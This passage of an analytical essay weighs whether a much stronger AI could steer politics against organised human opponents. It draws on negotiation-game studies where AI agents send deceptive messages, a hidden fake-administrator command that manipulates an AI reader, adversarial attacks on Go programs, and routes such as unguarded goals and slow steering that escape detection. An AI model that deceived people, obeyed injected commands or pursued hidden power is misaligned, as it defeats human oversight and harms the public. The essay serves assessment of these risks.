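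Negotiation also reduced the advantage of the best planner. Without messages, OpenAI's o3 beat the Chinese model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. With messages, both averaged about 41 points, and o3's lead was 0.65, too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its allies made it less likely to take their territory. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) similarly reports that the results of an older model, o1, fell sharply in Diplomacy when the players could negotiate. Both results are early evidence that a model good at planning isn't necessarily good at politics.

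AI defenders had a new weakness to commands hidden in the messages they read. In another of Duffy and colleagues' tests, one player had to win over rivals who all regarded it as an enemy, and a small model controlled every rival. Lying improved relations in 11 per cent of attempts, while hiding a fake administrator's command in the message worked in 31 per cent. A campaign that lets an AI read its incoming mail may therefore be open to a trick that would not fool a human assistant. The test used only one model as the target, and others may resist better.

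A more recent experiment included people. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a four-player game of conquest, similar to Risk, in which each player has a secret objective and sees only part of the map. Players can make private deals and break them. Forty university students and staff played 82 games in total, each against three AI opponents. The researchers then had AI agents play from the same starting positions.

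| Player | Games won |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.6% |
| Humans | 41.5% |
| A mixed pool of six AI models | 22.0% |

The difference between Gemini and the humans could easily be due to chance. The humans struck simpler deals and gave much less away, promising military support 0.06 times per deal, compared with 0.38 for the mixed pool. The AI agents' notes showed that they sent deceptive messages in about a fifth of their negotiations, and Gemini in nearly a third. When O'Neill and colleagues told the agents to deceive where necessary, their share of wins rose from 22.2 to 32.7 per cent. Since one instruction had this effect, results from models with default settings may understate what a determined user could achieve with them.

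AI players can also improve with practice against strong opponents. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) describes a small model that stored useful patterns from its games and reused them. This improved its results in Diplomacy by at least 8.8 per cent against opponents run by the much larger GPT-5.4.

None of these experiments put one AI far more capable than its opponents against several people who knew about it and could organise against it. Research on how AI agents form alliances has also barely begun, according to *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026).

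### How much stronger the AI would have to be

The model that O'Neill and colleagues use to rank players gives a rough idea of what extra opponents do to a strong player's chances. Each player has a strength, and the chance of winning is that player's strength divided by everybody's strengths added together. If each rival has a strength of 1 and the AI has a strength of w, its chance against n rivals is

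w/(w + n)

Gemini's 44.6 per cent against three rivals implies a w of about 2.4. Chess ratings use the same formula for two players, and a 400-point lead corresponds to a w of 10.

| AI's strength compared with each rival | Against one rival | Against three | Against ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 71% | 44% | 19% |
| 10 | 91% | 77% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 91% |

A player strong enough to win nine chess games out of ten would win only half of its contests against ten rivals. At a strength of 100, the number of rivals would hardly matter. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if political skill can reach roughly the bottom row, while Barak and Edelman's in effect implies that it levels off well before then. Today's AI performed near the top row in the games, but that doesn't settle where much better AI would be.

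If the rivals use AI too, w depends on how far behind theirs is. Suppose, for illustration, that AI makes a player ten times stronger with each year of progress. An AI a year ahead of three rivals' systems has a w of 10 and wins 77 per cent of the time. If it is six months ahead, w is about 3.2 and it wins 51 per cent of the time. An assessor should therefore ask which systems the opponents can get and how soon. Better access won't help the opponents, though, if their systems are secretly loyal to the steerer.

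The formula assumes a single winner and strengths that stay fixed. It also treats strength as one number, although a politician's strength includes money, office and allies. An AI with brilliant plans but no allies might have a low w until it gained some.

### The gaps in superhuman Go programs

A much stronger player can still have a weakness that a weaker player can exploit. The best programs for the board game Go have been far better than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could beat the attacker.

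Its most effective method was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late to save the ring. A strong amateur learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play.

In 2024, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* The first trained KataGo on positions from the attack, the second trained attacker and defender in turn over several rounds, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won between 78 and 91 per cent of their games against all three, mostly with variations on the same trick.

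An AI that steers politics better than people on average might therefore still make mistakes that opponents could learn to provoke. But the attackers in these experiments could practise as often as they liked against a program that did not change. Political opponents could do the same only if they could run the same model as the AI they faced. If that model were hidden or updated every week, they would have far fewer chances to practise. An AI steering politics can also lose one contest and move on to the next, whereas a single loss ends a game of Go.

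An AI could look for weaknesses in its opponents the same way, much as the simulated operators did by practising against Tian and Rizoiu's detector. An institution with fixed procedures, such as a regulator that always checks the same documents, is vulnerable in roughly the way KataGo was.

### Goals nobody guards, slow steering and other routes to power

One reply from people who still expect a capable AI to beat its opponents is that it could choose goals that nobody is defending. Thousands of people watch a presidential election, but perhaps a dozen follow the committee that writes a technical standard for government software. An AI that foresaw how much the standard would matter in ten years could get the version it wanted unopposed. This fits the chess analogy well, because a beginner often doesn't know which squares are worth defending.

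Guarded goals are still hard under this reply, so the assessor has to look at the unguarded ones. The reply is strongest when a plan needs only one obscure decision, because each further decision gives opponents another chance to notice. If each of 20 decisions has an independent 5 per cent chance of attracting a suspicious observer, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent, although that person may not recognise the wider plan. Obscure gains also have to become useful eventually. A software standard that quietly favours one company will attract the attention of rivals and reporters when that company starts winning every contract.

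Another reply is that an AI could steer too slowly for anyone to notice. This works poorly on opinion, because the effects of persuasion fade. If an AI moves opinion by 0.1 points each month and 60 per cent of the accumulated shift fades each month, the total never exceeds 0.17 points. If only 5 per cent fades each month, the limit is 2 points.

Slow steering works better on decisions that last, such as laws, contracts and appointments. An AI that influenced one appointment a year to a nine-member board with ten-year terms could have a majority after five years. But a slow campaign also gives opponents longer to find it. If the chance of detection is only 1 per cent each month, the chance over ten years is about 70 per cent. Anyone who makes this reply accepts that opponents could stop the steering if they saw it, and assumes that they won't see it.

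Another reply is that an AI could gain power by means other than politics, for example by making money, breaking into computers or running services that a country can't do without. This reply concedes the most of the three about contested steering, because it no longer claims that an AI could win in politics. It may still be right about the danger, but assessing it requires evidence about cyberattacks or economic control, and studies of persuasion and elections provide little of this evidence. Governments can also tax, regulate or shut down a business that becomes too powerful, so a steerer who takes this route may face the same opponents later, though the steerer would then have far more resources.

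### Observations that would change the estimate

Researchers could test several parts of this disagreement before anybody builds an AI of the kind in dispute.

| Test | Would support the claim that AI could steer against opponents | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI persuader and rivals with slightly older AI address the same people | Most of its unopposed effect remains a month later | The two sides roughly cancel out |
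| Detectors face coordinated operators they were not trained on, using current models | They miss most operators or flag too many real users | They catch most operators with few false alarms |
| People in a negotiation game know which player is a much stronger AI and can exclude it or change the rules | It still wins nearly every game | They combine and hold it to about an equal share |
| An AI-run firm competes for several years with a firm whose human managers use AI | Its lead grows as decisions take longer to pay off | Its lead is confined to short tasks |
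| A consenting institution lets a team try to steer an obscure decision | Nobody notices before the decision is final | Ordinary checks find the attempt |

Existing evidence covers only parts of these tests. The large persuasion experiments did not include an AI-assisted rival, and Tian and Rizoiu tested their detector against single accounts instead of coordinated groups. O'Neill and colleagues' game already allows deals and betrayals, so researchers could add a rule for excluding a player and tell the humans which opponent to fear.

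A test's design matters as much as its result. If a persuader's rivals have weaker AI, less money and a later start, the experiment can't show which of these decided the outcome. A detector should also be tested against operators who, like real ones, seldom learn whether it has flagged them.

Any single result will soon be out of date as AI improves, so researchers should repeat the same tests with each new generation of models, giving the defenders the AI they would realistically have at the time. If the steerer does better against these defenders with each generation, an assessor should take the chess analogy more seriously, even if the defenders are still winning.
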